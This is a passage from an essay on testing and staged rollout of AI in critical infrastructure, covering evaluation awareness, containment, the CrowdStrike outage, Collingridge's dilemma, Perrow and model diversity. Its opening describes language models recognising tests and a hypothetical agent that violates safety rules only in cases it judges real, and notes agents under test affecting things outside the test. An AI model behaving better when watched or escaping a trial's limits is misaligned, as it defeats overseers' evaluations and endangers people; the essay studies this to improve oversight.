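A trial is also unlike full use if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. Simple models, such as a sepsis score or a power-line detector, have no concept of being tested. Some of the most capable language models now often infer that they might be in a test, and may write this in their reasoning.

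*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour during the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use, although recognising a test does not prove that the model behaves better during it.

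Suppose an AI agent breaks a safety rule in 5% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of trial cases as tests, the trial will show a violation rate of 0.5%. If it classifies only 10% of real cases as tests, the violation rate in use will be 4.5%, nine times as high. A larger trial would estimate the 0.5% rate more precisely, but it would still understate the rate in use.

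Developers can make tests more realistic, and an early stage of a rollout gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested, because the work is real. But more realistic tests are harder to contain, since the most convincing test of an agent that can switch power lines would let it switch real ones.

### Premise 3: harm in the trial stays contained

A small trial normally exposes fewer people to harm. The limits on what a trial can affect are fairly clear for a physical device, since a detector connected to one breaker cannot open the others. They are less dependable for software that acts through networks. In 2026, AI agents under test caused effects outside the test. A utility testing such an agent should therefore limit its reach in a way the agent can't change, such as by giving it no connection to the live grid.

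Containment also depends on who is harmed. In San Francisco, those affected included ambulance crews and bus passengers who had not chosen to use a robotaxi. Smith writes that first responders are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of these vehicles.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is often an experiment on society, because some effects appear only once it is in use. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he proposes 16 conditions for judging whether such an experiment is acceptable. Several concern harm, and the first of these is that there should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. Those in charge should also monitor the experiment, contain its risks, scale it up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop it. They should avoid locking society into the technology or undermining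 its resilience.

Other conditions are that the people exposed to the experiment know about it, have some influence over it and can withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it, and its risks and benefits should be fairly distributed. Harm should be reversible, or the victims should receive compensation.

A patient in a pilot of an acne-prescribing app can stop using it, but a pedestrian can withdraw from a robotaxi trial only by staying off the streets. If the ability to withdraw were an absolute requirement, nobody could test such a car in public. It is more sensible to weigh the conditions together, and to require stronger public approval and tighter containment when people cannot opt out.

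### What staging could have limited

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 shows what can happen when a supplier does not limit how far a fault can spread, although it did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sends its customers' computers frequent updates for detecting new attacks. One update made Windows computers crash. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and emergency call centres lost systems they relied on. Many of the computers had to be repaired by hand, which overloaded the repair staff, another shared fallback.

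CrowdStrike later found that the update used 21 input fields while the software supplied only 20. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because none of them checked the contents of the 21st field, so their success did not reveal the fault.

CrowdStrike did not release updates of this kind in stages. If it had sent this one to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Other customers would have gone without the latest protection for that hour, which is harmful during an attack but much less harmful than the outage. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases.

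Staging worked so well in this calculation because a crashed computer is immediately obvious. Suppose instead that an update to a power-line detector raises the share of fallen lines it misses from 5% to 8%. If 100 lines fall each year across the whole network, a stage covering 1% of the network would see about one fallen line a year, so waiting an hour or even a month would not reveal the problem. To catch errors that are this hard to notice, the developer has to run the new version on a large set of recorded line faults before releasing it to any part of the network.

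### Premise 4: people act before dependence sets in

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. Small trials are meant to reveal the harm while the technology is still easy to change.

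Testing at small scale helps only if somebody acts on what it reveals. San Francisco's dispatchers struggled to reach Waymo in June 2025, when five calls took 38 minutes without an effective response. Six months later, during the blackout, they were on hold again. A law California passed in 2024 requires robotaxi companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds, but KQED reports that companies had until July 2026 to comply.

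Regulators can act faster after a visible failure. China suspended new permits for highly automated vehicles after the Wuhan stoppage, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension prevented further expansion but did not resolve what to do about services that people already used.

Pendleton and colleagues apply a version of Collingridge's argument to AI in critical infrastructure. In a December 2026 paper, they propose that governments and companies build in resilience now, using practices that have reduced the risks of earlier technologies. They argue that delay could make problems too expensive to fix, and that the current investment boom is strong enough to fund these measures. In 2024 they warned about dependence on a handful of cloud companies, and several large outages have since occurred.

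The case for acting early is persuasive for choices that are hard to reverse, such as removing manual controls. It is weaker for detailed technical rules, which could lock in today's methods before anyone knows which ones work. Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct. A utility could do this by keeping the old relay in service and securing a contractual right to return to the previous software. It would also have to keep the staff who could run the line without the model.

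### Perrow's objection

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a deeper reason to doubt that testing can prevent systemic failure. He argued that some systems combine complex interactions with tight coupling, meaning that one event follows another quickly with little slack in between. Small failures in these systems can interact in ways that nobody foresees, and operators have no time to understand them. Perrow concluded that such accidents are inevitable in these systems, however good the safety devices are. Extra safety devices can even add new interactions.

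*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies this view to AI. Companies are adding fast, unpredictable agents to already complex systems, so Jackson recommends that governments and companies assume "normal AI accidents" will happen and prepare to recover from them.

The usual reply to Perrow is research on "high reliability organisations". In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They attributed much of this record to constant training, attention to minor errors, and people with the authority to stop work. Perrow's defenders answer that serious accidents are still possible in these organisations, which also have unusually large budgets and stable tasks.

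Even an accident that is inevitable over a century can happen less often if engineers remove some of its causes, so Perrow's argument does not show that testing is useless. Perrow also gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it hard to identify the systems where his conclusion holds. His argument better supports limiting the damage from an accident, for example by adding slack. In San Francisco, a car that could leave the traffic lane while it waited for an answer would have given the remote assistants more time.

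### The cost of delay

Testing can lead to more deaths if it delays an AI that would save lives. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared introducing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional American deaths over about three decades. But their model measures safety as an average death rate, so it leaves out the risk of a flaw that makes a whole fleet fail on the same day.

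A simple calculation can include both dangers. Suppose an AI system would save 200 lives a year across a country's hospitals. A year-long trial in a tenth of them would delay the benefit elsewhere, and 180 more people would die. Suppose also that the system may have a hidden fault that would kill 2,000 people after a national rollout. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out any deaths the fault causes during the trial.

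| Length of trial | Lives lost to delay | Chance of revealing the fault, if it exists | The trial saves lives overall if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 15 | 40% | About 2% |
| One year | 180 | 60% | 15% |

The one-month trial is worthwhile even if the fault is unlikely. Extending it to a year would result in another 165 deaths and add only 20 percentage points to the chance of finding the fault. The extension would save lives overall only if the chance of a fault is above about 41% (165 ÷ 400). The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible wherever common faults appear early. Where it holds, it supports a short, intensive trial followed by a staged rollout, which delivers some of the benefit while evidence accumulates.

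The calculation would change if the harm took years to appear, as with interval cancers in breast screening. It also assumes that the system's benefit is real, which the trial may be partly meant to test.

Jackson argues that countries or companies that adopt AI later but manage its risks better could end up ahead, because accidents cancel out part of the benefit. The argument rests on hypothetical scenarios, so it shows that caution can help but not how often it does.

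### What testing needs beside it

Using different models protects against failures with a common cause. Suppose ten utilities use detectors that each fail in 1% of storms. If all ten use the same model, they all fail together in 1% of storms. If they use ten models that fail independently, they will almost never all fail in the same storm, but the chance that at least one fails rises to nearly 10%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so diversity helps when simultaneous failures do disproportionate harm, for example because the utilities rely on each other's repair crews.

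Diversity has a drawback if some models are better than others. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that using a single algorithm everywhere is less harmful than critics suppose. They grant that a mixture has the advantage of drawing on more information, but only if the single algorithm is no better than each of the alternatives. They write mainly about hiring, where organisations don't rely on each other's repair crews, but the warning about quality also applies to hospitals and utilities. Replacing a good detector with a bad one to add variety could leave more lines live.

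Buying from different companies may also provide less diversity than it seems to. Different products may depend on the same underlying model or cloud provider, or they may make similar errors even without a shared supplier, according to research by Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen reported in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). The findings come from 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and do not measure how often either problem occurs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and the results on language models suggest that similar errors are a real concern. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that ordinary training often fails to produce diverse models unless developers aim for diversity. A conventional relay that works on a different physical principle may be a better backup than another neural network.

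A manual fallback helps only if it can cope with many failures at once. KQED reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars in March 2026. Whether that is enough depends on how many cars need help in the same minute, which the ratio does not show. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the engineering professor Missy Cummings, who argues that regulators should set rules for remote assistance. Staff also need regular practice, since people may lose skills they stop using.

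San Francisco asks companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test those plans in exercises with local agencies. This sensibly addresses the weakness in premise 2, because a company would have to show that its fallback still works before each expansion, instead of relying on an approval for a much smaller service.

Authorities and operators can also limit how much of a sector depends on one thing. A group of utilities might agree that no software update will reach more than a quarter of their breakers in the same week. A faulty update would then disable at most a quarter of the breakers before anyone noticed, and the utilities could keep enough crews to operate that many by hand. The limit would delay urgent security fixes, so those would need an exception with a shorter wait between stages. The limit also would not protect against a flaw present in every version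 from the start.
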